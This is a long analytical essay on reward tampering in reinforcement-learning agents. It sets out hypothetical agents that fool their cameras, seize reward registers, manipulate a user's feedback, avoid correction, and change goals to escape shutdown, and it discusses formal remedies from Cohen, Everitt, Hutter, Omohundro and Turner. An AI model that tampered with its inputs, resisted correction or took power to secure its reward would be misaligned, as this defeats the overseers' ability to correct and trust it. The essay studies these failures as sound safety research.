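Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* explains the argument step by step, starting with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual problem of choosing a bad measure, because an agent that made the number on the box go up would be making the world better.

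The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has ever received. In terms of probability,

P(past rewards | distal) / P(past rewards | proximal) = 1,

so the data leave the odds between them exactly where they started. More data of the same kind won't help, however carefully the designers collect it.

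The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. As Cohen and Hutter explain in an article republished by The Decoder, the reward will then match the paper, and "past rewards match the number on the box" will no longer be true. From then on, the agent will try to maximise the number the camera sees. In the rose garden, this would be plan B, which the robot would have discovered by testing an ambiguity in its own training.

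The argument has six assumptions. In the interview, Cohen is frank about where they might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without working out its goal as it goes along |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | A "pessimistic" agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible, and so avoids anything new |
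| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | An agent that has only ever played chess |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | A short-sighted agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, gaining lasting control over the reward is probably possible | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, able only to display text, and indifferent to what happens after the operator leaves |
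| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game that it is possible to win | An agent not much more advanced than we are |

Assumptions 1 to 4 are meant to show that the agent would come to prefer tampering. The last two support the further conclusion that the agent would take power from humans to protect its reward. This conclusion depends on what it takes to keep a reward secure.

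The rose garden shows how assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose the robot has N days left and can earn 100 a day by gardening. It gives probability p to the proximal hypothesis, on which a picture would earn 1,000 a day, while on the distal hypothesis a picture earns nothing. Spending the first day on a test, and then doing whatever pays best, changes its expected total reward by

900pN − 100(1 − p).

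The first term is the extra reward if pictures work, and the second is the day's wages lost if they don't. If p is 1%, the test is worth doing if the robot has more than 11 days left. If p is one in a billion, the robot would need to plan about 300,000 years ahead for the test to be worth doing. A robot that cared about only the next five days would run the test only if p were above roughly 2%.

A great deal therefore depends on p, the subject of assumption 3. Cohen thinks that a chess program would give the proximal hypothesis almost no weight, because "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a game and rewards me when it registers a win". But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so for that agent the hypothesis about the camera is hardly more complicated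 than the one about the box, and dismissing it would be oddly dogmatic. This is plausible, but it is an informal judgement about simplicity, and nobody has measured the prior of an agent as advanced as the one Cohen has in mind.

### Objections to the argument

One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that covered cameras don't count. The designers could cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that this would only replace the proximal hypothesis with a slightly longer one, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But he thought enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too unwieldy for the agent to consider, and he would like people to study this possibility.

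His other interviewer asked why the agent would stop at the camera when it could go straight to the memory cell that stores the reward, which would be plan C. Cohen agreed that setting the cell to its maximum could be the best thing to do, but only if the agent also stopped people from resetting it or switching the computer off. Even if the objection is right, the agent would still tamper, but with the memory cell instead of the camera.

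A more fundamental objection is that training uses reward to adjust an agent, and the agent needn't want it. Whether training produces reward maximisers is a large question of its own. Cohen's short answer uses an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must watch the score to learn what each game requires. It must therefore treat some observation as information about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also concedes that an agent could be so convinced of the distal hypothesis that it never considered tampering. He would say that a chess program like this believes reward comes only from winning, and critics would say that it just wants to win, but he thinks both descriptions fit the same program.

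I think the weakest step is the experiment with the paper. The result refutes the distal hypothesis only if that hypothesis is about which number will arrive. Suppose the gardening robot's goal is roses and it treats the reward as a report on how many there are. When it holds up a picture and receives 1,000, it learns that a picture can fool the camera. It has no reason to conclude that it wanted pictures all along, just as a father who gets a phone call falsely reporting that his daughter is safe has no reason to conclude that he wanted the call.

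Cohen could answer that the reward was the robot's only source for the idea that it wants roses. His argument doesn't apply to a robot whose designer has fixed u in advance, because no experiment could change what that robot values. But he knows of no convincing way to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions accordingly, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. If the designers have to rely on feedback, they need an agent that learns from reward while allowing that the reward may be false.

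### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter tried to design such an agent. It assumes that there is a true utility function, which it doesn't know, and it uses the rewards it receives to learn which function that is. Let C(u) be the probability it gives to u being the true function, and C(u | s, r) the probability it gives to u after receiving reward r in state s. The value of an action is then

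V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

added up over every state, reward and utility function. Only u(s) counts as valuable in this formula, so the agent seems to care about the world.

This agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. It assumes that every reward equals the true utility of the state, so after receiving r in state s it keeps only the utility functions with u(s) = r. The average of u(s) over the remaining functions is therefore r, and V(a) reduces to R(a). If the gardening robot worked this way, it would predict that overwriting the register would give it a reward of 1,000,000, and that it would then take this reward as strong evidence that a bare garden with a broken register is worth 1,000,000. It would choose plan C to reach that state.

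Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. For any state, the agent predicts how likely it is to *receive* a given reward there and, separately, how likely the state is to be *worth* that much, according to its current beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every state the action might lead to. Plan C fails this test because the robot is almost certain it would receive 1,000,000 but thinks it very unlikely that a bare garden is worth so much. Plan B fails in the same way.

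For the actions that remain, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, but it can still learn from the rewards it gets. The paper compares the rule to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any, but seeing milk should. An action that breaks the rule is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

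The designer no longer has to list the ways in which a robot might tamper with its sensors. But she has to supply starting beliefs about what might be valuable, and these must agree with the robot's predictions about reward whenever the reward has not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. Their proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Over a longer period, a robot that updated C(u) after each reward and then maximised its latest best guess about what is valuable would pursue a slightly different goal at every step.

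## Whether an agent would rewrite its own goal to make it easier

A gardening robot whose goal shifts a little after every reward could try to steer the shift, either to keep its current goal or to move towards one that takes less work. Premise (3) of the efficiency argument, that the agent will take the route that needs less effort, seems to favour the easier goal. Growing roses takes years of digging and watering, but a robot that can edit its own program could adopt a goal that a bare garden would satisfy. In the 2015 LessWrong thread, pinyaka compared making such an edit to becoming a monk. Whether a robot would make the edit depends on which goal it uses to judge it.

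### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose the robot expects to grow 1,000 roses over its working life if it leaves its program alone. It could instead replace its evaluator, the part of the program that scores outcomes, with one that returns 1,000,000 whatever happens. The new evaluator would give it no reason to prefer watering to standing still, so the robot expects to grow no roses if it makes the change.

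| Choice | Roses the robot expects | What its later evaluator will report |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Install the new evaluator | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A designer could make the robot compare these choices by its present goal or by its later report:

Present goal: N(c) = Σₛ P(s | c) u(s)

Later report: L(c) = Σₛ P(s | c) u_c(s)

N, the world-state maximiser's formula, scores outcomes with u, the robot's current evaluator. L scores them with u_c, the evaluator the robot will have after choosing whether to edit its program (the choice c). A robot that uses N scores keeping its program at 1,000 and editing it at 0, so it leaves the program alone. If it uses L, editing scores 1,000,000 instead of 0, so it installs the new evaluator.

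The two robots can be equally intelligent, and they make the same predictions about the roses and the report. The robot that uses N has a present evaluator that counts roses, so it treats the 1,000,000 as just a fact about what a memory chip will contain.

This robot would still edit itself in other ways. It would install a faster planner or a better model of greenfly, because both lead to more roses. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) points out that such an improvement benefits the system for the rest of its existence, but that an accidental change of goal does damage for just as long. He imagines a book-loving machine that adopts the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) therefore predicts that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and will also protect whatever they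 use to measure utility.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". He explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final (or terminal) goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which a sensible agent revises all the time. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than survival, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as one of them goes on pursuing the goal.

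Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more extreme example in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a machine that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It understands itself completely and can change any part of itself, but it makes only the changes that lead to the most cubes. Readers often feel that such a machine must be missing something, because it could make itself happy instead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it needn't be wrong about anything, since it can correctly predict that this change would make it happy and result in fewer cubes.

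### Whether the evaluator's output is the real goal

Pinyaka would have said that N doesn't describe any real machine, because a planner really aims for a report of success from its own evaluator.

The robot carries out whichever plan its evaluator scores highest, but it can use the scores to choose between plans without wanting a high score. Similarly, a hiker who wants the shortest walk to a hut picks the shortest route on her map. Redrawing the map to make a route look shorter would not reduce the distance she has to walk.

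Pinyaka's claim also leads to a regress. Suppose the robot's real goal is a report of success from its evaluator. The robot then needs some further part to score plans by whether they would produce that report. By pinyaka's reasoning, the real goal would now be a high score from that further part, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some evaluator can choose plans without its own output being the robot's goal. If an evaluator that looks for reports of success can do this, so can one that counts roses.

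Others in the thread replied similarly. One wrote that a paperclip-making machine values worlds with many paperclips rather than worlds in which its goal has been satisfied. Pinyaka conceded after reading an account of a goal system in which a machine has to justify each subgoal by the goal above it. In such a system, "replace my main goal" is another candidate subgoal, and the goal of making paperclips gives the machine no reason to adopt it.

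None of this shows that a particular machine uses N. Omohundro's example is a chess robot told to maximise the register that counts its wins. The robot could increase the register without playing chess. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call such a register a "utilometer". If a machine seized its utilometer, they would say that its goal had been a high reading all along and that we were mistaken about it.

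When an agent appears to rewrite its own goal, we have probably misread what the goal was. But this makes the principle that agents keep their goals much less reassuring, because if we explain every apparent exception this way, nothing a machine did could count against the principle.

### People who lower their sights

People sometimes seem to swap a hard goal for an easier one, but the change may serve another goal they already have. A man who gives up his ambition to be famous, and is happier for it, probably already wanted peace of mind as well as fame. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake later. She may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or want the experience of being a parent.

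Bostrom adds that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and that some of those goals conflict. This makes people poor examples of N, but they aren't good examples of L either. Suppose a woman with a sick son could take a pill that would make her stop caring whether he recovered. She would feel better and her standards would be far easier to meet, so she should take the pill if she judged it by how satisfied she would be afterwards. Most parents would presumably be horrified by the offer, because the boy would be just as ill.

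### Whether a goal about roses would survive self-examination

Some sceptics think these examples assume that the machine already has a reliable goal about things in the outside world, which nobody knows how to give a powerful machine. A machine that examined itself closely might also reject such a goal. It would look up "rose" in its own program, find a pattern of numbers, and conclude that it had been deluded about its true purpose. On this view, it would then behave like a believer who did good works to get to heaven and has lost his faith.

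The believer did good works to get to heaven, so he loses his reason for doing them when he stops believing in it. The robot has learned only how its program represents roses, not that roses don't exist or that its gardening won't produce them. People who find out that their love for their children depends on brain chemistry don't usually conclude that they loved the chemistry.

A harder problem arises when the robot's model of the world changes. Bostrom mentions in a note that an agent which revises its basic categories may need to translate its goal into the new ones. Suppose the robot's first model of the garden contains objects labelled "rose", and its improved model contains only cells and molecules. The old evaluator scores states of the old model, so it may give no score to states of the new one. The robot can't use N to choose a translation, because N relies on the evaluator that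 needs translating. A translation might count a cut flower, a seed or rose DNA in a freezer as a rose, and some of these would be very easy to produce by the million. The sceptics' worry seems strongest here, because the robot could end up with an easier goal without ever having preferred one.

Omohundro expects a self-improving system to sort out such problems by making its goals explicit and consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. But avoiding this waste only requires some consistent utility function, and "maximise the register" is as consistent as "win at chess" and considerably easier to write down. Neither the sceptics nor their opponents have a proof that covers realistic machines.

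### Planning with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem in a technical design, in work published in 2007 on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the program imagine possible futures and score them with the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does and doesn't prevent. A standard reinforcement learner at step k tries to maximise

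Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

summed over all later steps t. Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

so it scores every future state with the settings it has at step k. This is the difference between L and N, spread over many steps.

Everitt and colleagues check for tampering by drawing a diagram of causes. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to its reward. For the standard learner, one chain runs

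action → later reward function → reward,

so it may have a reason to change the function. Scoring with the current function breaks the last link. The method can show that a reason is absent, but a chain of arrows doesn't prove that the agent will act on it.

Another chain may remain. A robot that foresees that its later self will follow a later reward function has the chain

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward,

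with the reward now scored by the current function. It has a reason to make sure that its later self keeps the same goal, which is Omohundro's prediction in the form of a diagram. A robot can lack this reason if its designer makes it plan as if its later self would follow the current function regardless of what happens to it.

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but they mistakenly installed a reward function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing in the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The grid also has tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. Everitt and colleagues derive what an ideal agent of each kind would do.

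| How the agent plans | What happens to its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | It makes both rocks and diamonds pay +1 | Both |
| It uses its current function and foresees that its later self may use another | It avoids the user and the tiles, so nothing changes | Rocks |
| It uses its current function and ignores the possibility of change | It passes the user, who corrects the function | Diamonds |
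| It treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | It learns the intended goal from the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The rock collector shows that an agent can keep its goal even when the goal is a bad one. It would never wirehead by changing its reward function, but it also avoids the one person who could correct it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) similarly predicts that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The paper also notes exceptions to this resistance when the alternatives are worse.

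An agent that ignores the possibility that its goal will change is easier to correct, but it won't protect its goal from accidents. It can also contradict itself, by carrying rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues mention evidence that common learning algorithms may already differ in whether they account for future changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action it will actually take next, may naturally do so, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action it could take next, may naturally ignore them.

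These results depend on three assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, it must score states of the world rather than its own settings, and changes to it must not reveal anything useful about what will happen next. The third isn't needed for the agent that ignores change. Everitt and colleagues expect all three to fail in some real settings. For example, an agent might alter its reward function just to see how the user reacts.

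### Learning a goal without choosing the easiest one

An agent that is still learning its goal can make the goal easier in a subtler way, by manipulating the evidence about what that goal is. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want roses or dandelions. It can grow 1,000 roses or 10,000 dandelions, and each flower is worth 1 if it is the kind she wants and 0 otherwise. The robot can ask her which she wants, or it can tamper with its microphone so that it hears "dandelions" whatever she says.

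If it scores each plan by what it will believe afterwards, asking is worth

½ × 1,000 + ½ × 10,000 = 5,500,

and doctoring the microphone is worth 10,000, because the robot will then be sure that she wants dandelions. If it uses its present beliefs throughout, doctoring the microphone is worth only 5,000, since there is an even chance that she wants roses and will get 10,000 weeds. Asking is still worth 5,500, so the robot asks.

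Everitt and Hutter warn that two established ways of learning goals from people, inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, are open to this kind of tampering in their simplest forms. The restriction on actions in their value reinforcement learning rules it out by guaranteeing that

C(u) = Σᵣ P(r | s) C(u | s, r)

for every state s that the action might lead to. On the left is the probability the robot now gives to u being the true utility function. On the right is the average of the probabilities it might give to u after seeing the evidence r. An honest question passes the test, because the robot has an even chance of becoming certain of dandelions and an even chance of ruling them out, which averages to ½. Doctoring the microphone fails, because it would take the probability of dandelions from ½ to 1 every time.

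Everitt and colleagues show why it is hard to choose the starting beliefs for any agent that treats a person's responses as evidence about a hidden goal. The designer must tell the agent how people's words and actions relate to what they want, and the agent can't check this against data because it never observes the true goal. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

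Another design avoids this difficulty by having the agent act on the answer the user *would* have given if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user's real answer. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the hypothetical case. Designs of this sort also don't rule out getting information by unpleasant means, and an agent could interrogate its owner by force to learn her preferences.

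### Fooling a goal that stays the same

An agent can leave its reward function alone and still cheat by controlling the function's input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another version of their grid, the agent sees only four tiles and can cover its view with fake diamonds. It then walks to the goal area, where its reward function counts the fake diamonds as real.

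Planning with the current reward function doesn't prevent an agent from faking its sensor input. The agent uses that function to score the images it expects to see, and faked images can score highly. For example, a robot whose function counts roses in its camera image will refuse to rewrite the function, but will still hold a picture of roses up to the camera.

Rewriting the reward function and tampering with its inputs are separate problems, partly because the reward function is a program, so the agent can run the current version on any input it can imagine. The agent has no comparable program for working out what an untampered camera would show in an imagined world. It does have one reason not to block its camera, which is that it needs accurate observations to plan. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera, which the agent could cover without blinding itself.

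Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and gives reward only for following one approved sequence of actions. In the grid, that sequence would be going up a tile, moving right and then stopping. This works in principle whenever a fixed policy can reliably do the task, but anyone who could write such a reward function might as well program the actions directly. It also can't stop an agent from replacing the function, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward after the replacement.

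The other remedy is Hibbard's proposal to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its latest observation. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the agent's reason to fool the camera, provided the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly.

That condition is hard to meet if the beliefs keep changing form. Suppose the robot records a 90% chance of roses and a 10% chance of weeds as (0.9, 0.1). Further training might produce a model that stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updates the reward function, it will score a probable rose bed as a probable weed patch. A robot that foresaw this might resist improvements to its understanding, or insist on updating its reward function at the same time. It might also find beliefs that the function wrongly scores highly, and work towards having them.

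A single agent can combine several of these remedies. Under the stated assumptions, such an agent would have no reason to tamper with its reward function or the function's inputs. Its goal could still be badly chosen, and the analysis doesn't cover whether training would produce an agent that plans this way.

### When one part of an agent games the rest

A real system may have several parts, unlike the single planner discussed so far. One part might suggest plans, another predict their results, a third score the predictions and a fourth choose what to do. The scoring part's goal might be about roses, while the choosing part has learned to get high scores.

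Suppose the choosing part can either garden or rewire the scorer. The scorer rates gardening at 8 today and will rate it at 8 again tomorrow. It rates the rewiring plan at only 2 today, because that plan grows no roses, but the rewired scorer will give 1,000 tomorrow. A chooser that picks today's highest score will garden. A chooser that maximises the total over both days will rewire the scorer, because 1,002 is more than 16. The robot would then appear to have abandoned its goal for an easier one, even though the scorer, which represents the goal, had correctly rated rewiring below gardening.

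This failure requires the chooser to care about future scores, and there is no obvious reason to train it to do so when its job is only to pick the best option on offer today. A part that suggests plans or makes predictions likewise has no obvious reason to seek power for itself if every plan goes to the scorer for approval. The danger is therefore that one of the parts acquires an aim beyond its own task, rather than that the parts become more capable. Even a designer who has written a sound utility function needs to check for this.

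### When the goal is an object in the world

Theorists often draw the agent as a box outside its environment, sending out actions and taking in observations. But a physical robot is part of its environment, and its goal is stored on a chip that rain or a screwdriver can reach. Researchers call this embedded agency, and Everitt and colleagues regard reward tampering as one of the problems it creates.

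Embedding brings risks even for a robot that uses N. It might fail to recognise the chip as its own memory and strip out the circuit for copper wire to tie up the roses. That would be a mistake by its present goal, but it could be permanent. The robot also has to predict what its edited self would do, and an upgraded self may be cleverer than the robot making the prediction. If each upgrade carried an independent 1% risk of corrupting the goal unnoticed, the chance of the goal surviving 100 upgrades would be about 37%. This would be drift rather than wireheading, because the corrupted goal would not be especially likely to be an easy one.

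Embedding can also give an agent good reasons to change its goal. Omohundro predicts that systems will preserve their utility functions, but lists three exceptions, all of which he attributes to the function having a physical form. In one, a contrived machine's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. It does best by overwriting the function with zero, so pursuing its present goal leads to something very like wireheading. In another, a machine short of memory might delete a part of its goal that it never expects to use. For example, a gardening robot could delete its preferences about roses on Mars.

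### Strategic reasons to change a goal

Omohundro's remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, depends on other agents. A machine might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the function to its rivals. Revenge uses up resources, but a rival who knows the machine wants it may decide not to attack.

Miller and colleagues develop this into a longer argument, with a story about a machine that wants only paperclips. The machine realises that its programmers will probably turn it off, and it considers promising to look after their interests. But the programmers can work out that it would have no reason to keep its promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. It later makes its code easier to read, so that people can see it isn't pretending.

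The same calculation applies to a robot that grows roses. Suppose it would grow 1,000 roses if left running, but its nervous owner is 90% likely to scrap it first. If it keeps its present goal, it can expect to grow 100 roses. If it really came to care about her as well, it might grow only 600, but she would leave it running. Judged by its present goal, the change would gain it 500 roses.

Miller and colleagues think most changes of this kind will meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change, but one fighting for survival among equals might give up nearly all of its original goal for whatever made the others treat it well. They see this as a counterexample to a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality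 thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

In these cases the agent is still using N, and the goals it adopts aren't usually easier. The robot that comes to care about its owner has taken on extra work. But an agent using N could still adopt a trivially easy goal if someone offered it enough in return. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor machine might accept money to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might agree to partly change its goals to avoid destruction. Similarly, a rival gardener could offer to plant 2,000 roses if the robot installed the evaluator that always returns 1,000,000. If the robot trusted the offer, it would accept to gain the extra 1,000 roses, though afterwards it wouldn't care whether the rival had planted them.

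## What training by reward makes an agent want

A robot can protect its goal only once it has one, and in the examples so far a designer wrote the goal down as a formula. People who build learning systems usually choose only what to reward, and training determines what the system wants. For these systems, premise (1) of the efficiency argument is a claim about what training makes them want. Suppose people reward a robot for picking up litter. The premise is true of that robot if the training makes it want the reward, and false if the training makes it want a clean floor.

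### How a value estimate learns from reward

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate of how much reward is likely to follow from each situation. Engineers call this estimate a value function. It differs from the reward function, which scores only what has just happened. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it updates its estimate by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

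The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expects after seeing the next step and what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves to close the gap.

Suppose the robot sees a can, carries it to the bin and drops it in, and a person then presses a button that delivers a reward of 1. If the robot held the button down itself, it would receive 10, but it has never gone near the button. With α = ½ and γ = 1, its estimates change like this:

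| Cans binned | Seeing a can | Holding a can over the bin | Standing at the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever came before it. Nobody rewarded the robot for seeing a can, but it soon learns to value the sight of one. The button gives ten times as much reward as a can, but the robot's value estimates don't reflect this.

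Real situations never repeat exactly, so a practical learner scores the features of a situation and adds up the scores. What it ends up valuing depends on which features it noticed and when. Suppose that the can always drops into the bin and the button always goes down together, just before the reward. If the robot notices both from the start, each ends up with a score of ½, because every update raises both scores equally until they add up to 1. But if the robot learns about cans first and only later gets a camera that can see the button, the can already has a score of 1. The robot then predicts the reward perfectly, so the prediction error is 0 and the button gets no credit.

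### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward probably won't produce agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. His argument can be laid out in five steps:

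1. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Early in training, those thoughts are mostly about the task.
3. Training therefore builds motives that concern the task.
4. By the time the agent understands what the reward button does, it judges the plan of pressing it by those motives.
5. Judged that way, the plan is bad, because an agent that pressed the button would come to care about pressing it and would neglect the task.

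Turner illustrates the first step with someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward doesn't automatically create a thought about reward. If the person had been thinking that the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead. Turner agrees that this is one path to wireheading.

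To make the fourth step vivid, he replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". A robot that has learned to care about litter works out that pressing the button would update its cognition so that it pressed the button more often. It is hard to see why a robot that cares about litter would want that. (This is the reasoning by which agents protect their goals, applied to a goal that came from training.)

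The second step needs more support than Turner gives it. He imagines a critic asking why the young robot wouldn't think "if putting litter away leads to reward, do it". He answers that, if the robot works in a blue room, it might as well think "if putting litter away leads to the wall being blue, do it". This shows that we can't assume the robot thinks about reward just because its designers call it that. But putting litter away still leads to reward when the robot moves to rooms without blue walls.

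Turner added in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly, without using a model of what its actions will lead to. A basic version of the rule is

θ ← θ + α r ∇log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the settings of the agent's neural network and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. After each action, the rule shifts the settings so that the same action becomes more likely, in proportion to the reward. If the robot has never pressed the button, pressing has never been the a in this formula.

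The rule makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, but it doesn't refer to the thoughts behind them. Turner corrected his essay on this point in November 2022, withdrawing the general claim that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before the reward. The first step is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a robot might become better at binning cans through a stronger interest in cans, in tidiness or in the person with the button, and the rule doesn't determine which.

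His conclusion is also more moderate than his title. He expects intelligent agents trained by reward to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary value. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So premise (1) may be nearly true of pizza. In his view it is false of dogs, because people come to care about their dogs for the dogs' own sake, and he thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

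### Exploration and planning

Turner's argument depends on the agent not having tried the shortcut, but some methods of finding the best behaviour consider every option. Value iteration, for example, starts from a complete description of the world and repeatedly passes value from each state to its neighbours. The reward of 10 for pressing the button would spread to every place from which the robot could reach the button, and the robot would set off to press it. In Turner's example, an algorithm of this kind would send you across the world to take cocaine, because the drug's high reward would eventually spread to wherever you are now.

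Turner replies that real agents don't satisfy the conditions of these theorems, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This is convincing for a robot on a building site, but less so for software, because developers can run thousands of copies in a simulation and restart any that are destroyed.

An agent that plans may not need to try the shortcut. If it has learned to predict reward and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, it only has to work out that holding down the button would give a reward of 10. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised planner behind the maze demonstration, maximises reward by definition, but he denies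 that practical training leads towards anything like AIXI.

Much of this disagreement is about which machines people will build. A planner that scores its plans by predicted reward is the reward maximiser from the rose garden, and Turner's argument doesn't apply to it. But a planner can also score its plans with a learned value function, like the one in the table above, and its values may not yet reflect what it has learned about reward. The robot could correctly predict that the button gives a reward of 10 while its value function assigns the button 0.

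### Agents that already know about training

Turner's second step assumed that an agent learns about its task before it learns about reward. That fairly describes an animal or a robot that starts from nothing, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a different order. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text before rewarding them for anything, and some of that text is about reward, graders and programs that cheat.

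A thought such as "the grader will probably check the last line" could therefore occur in the first attempt that earns a reward. If the thought helps, training can strengthen it by the same mechanism Turner described for thoughts about pizza. The earlier training text also includes many stories about clever machines that crave reward, and a model might imitate those machines. Turner noted in his essay that he had not yet analysed the effects of this earlier training. He has since given up the argument that thoughts about reward must arrive too late to become a primary motive.

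An agent can still know about reward without wanting it. Most adults know that heroin produces intense pleasure, but few want to take it just because they know this. If an agent understands reward early in training, however, there is no guarantee that motives about the task will form first.

### Selection for whatever scores best

A different reply is based on which agents survive training, not on what they think. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it may seem bound to favour agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading genes without producing creatures that care mainly about spreading them. He adds that if the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching that object and, if it is the only red thing around, for reaching red things.

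This works only as long as reward matches how well the robot does the task. Suppose the person with the button sometimes can't see that the robot has pushed a can under the rug, and rewards it. A robot that aimed at reward would collect those rewards and one devoted to clean floors would not, so selection favours the reward-seeker. It equally favours a robot that has picked up a taste for pushing cans under rugs and has no thoughts about reward.

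Training on varied tasks might favour an agent that wants reward, because asking "what will get me rewarded here?" helps with every task, while a taste for rugs helps only with cans. The rule for scoring features gives the same result. Suppose the robot learns ten tasks, each with its own feature, and the grader's approval is a feature of all ten. If every score starts at 0 and each task gives a reward of 1, approval ends up with a score of 10/11 and each task's own feature with 1/11, because approval gains a little from every task while the others gain only from their own. With a single task, each of the two features would have scored 1/2. Turner himself mentions this possibility, though he points out that broad training also selects for agents that simply do what earns the reward.

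*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the idea into a toy model of training. Let p be the share of attempts in which an AI reasons about how to get reward, let s_R be its success rate in those attempts, and let s_L be its success rate in the rest. If the success rates stay fixed, p changes roughly according to

dp/dt = a p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L),

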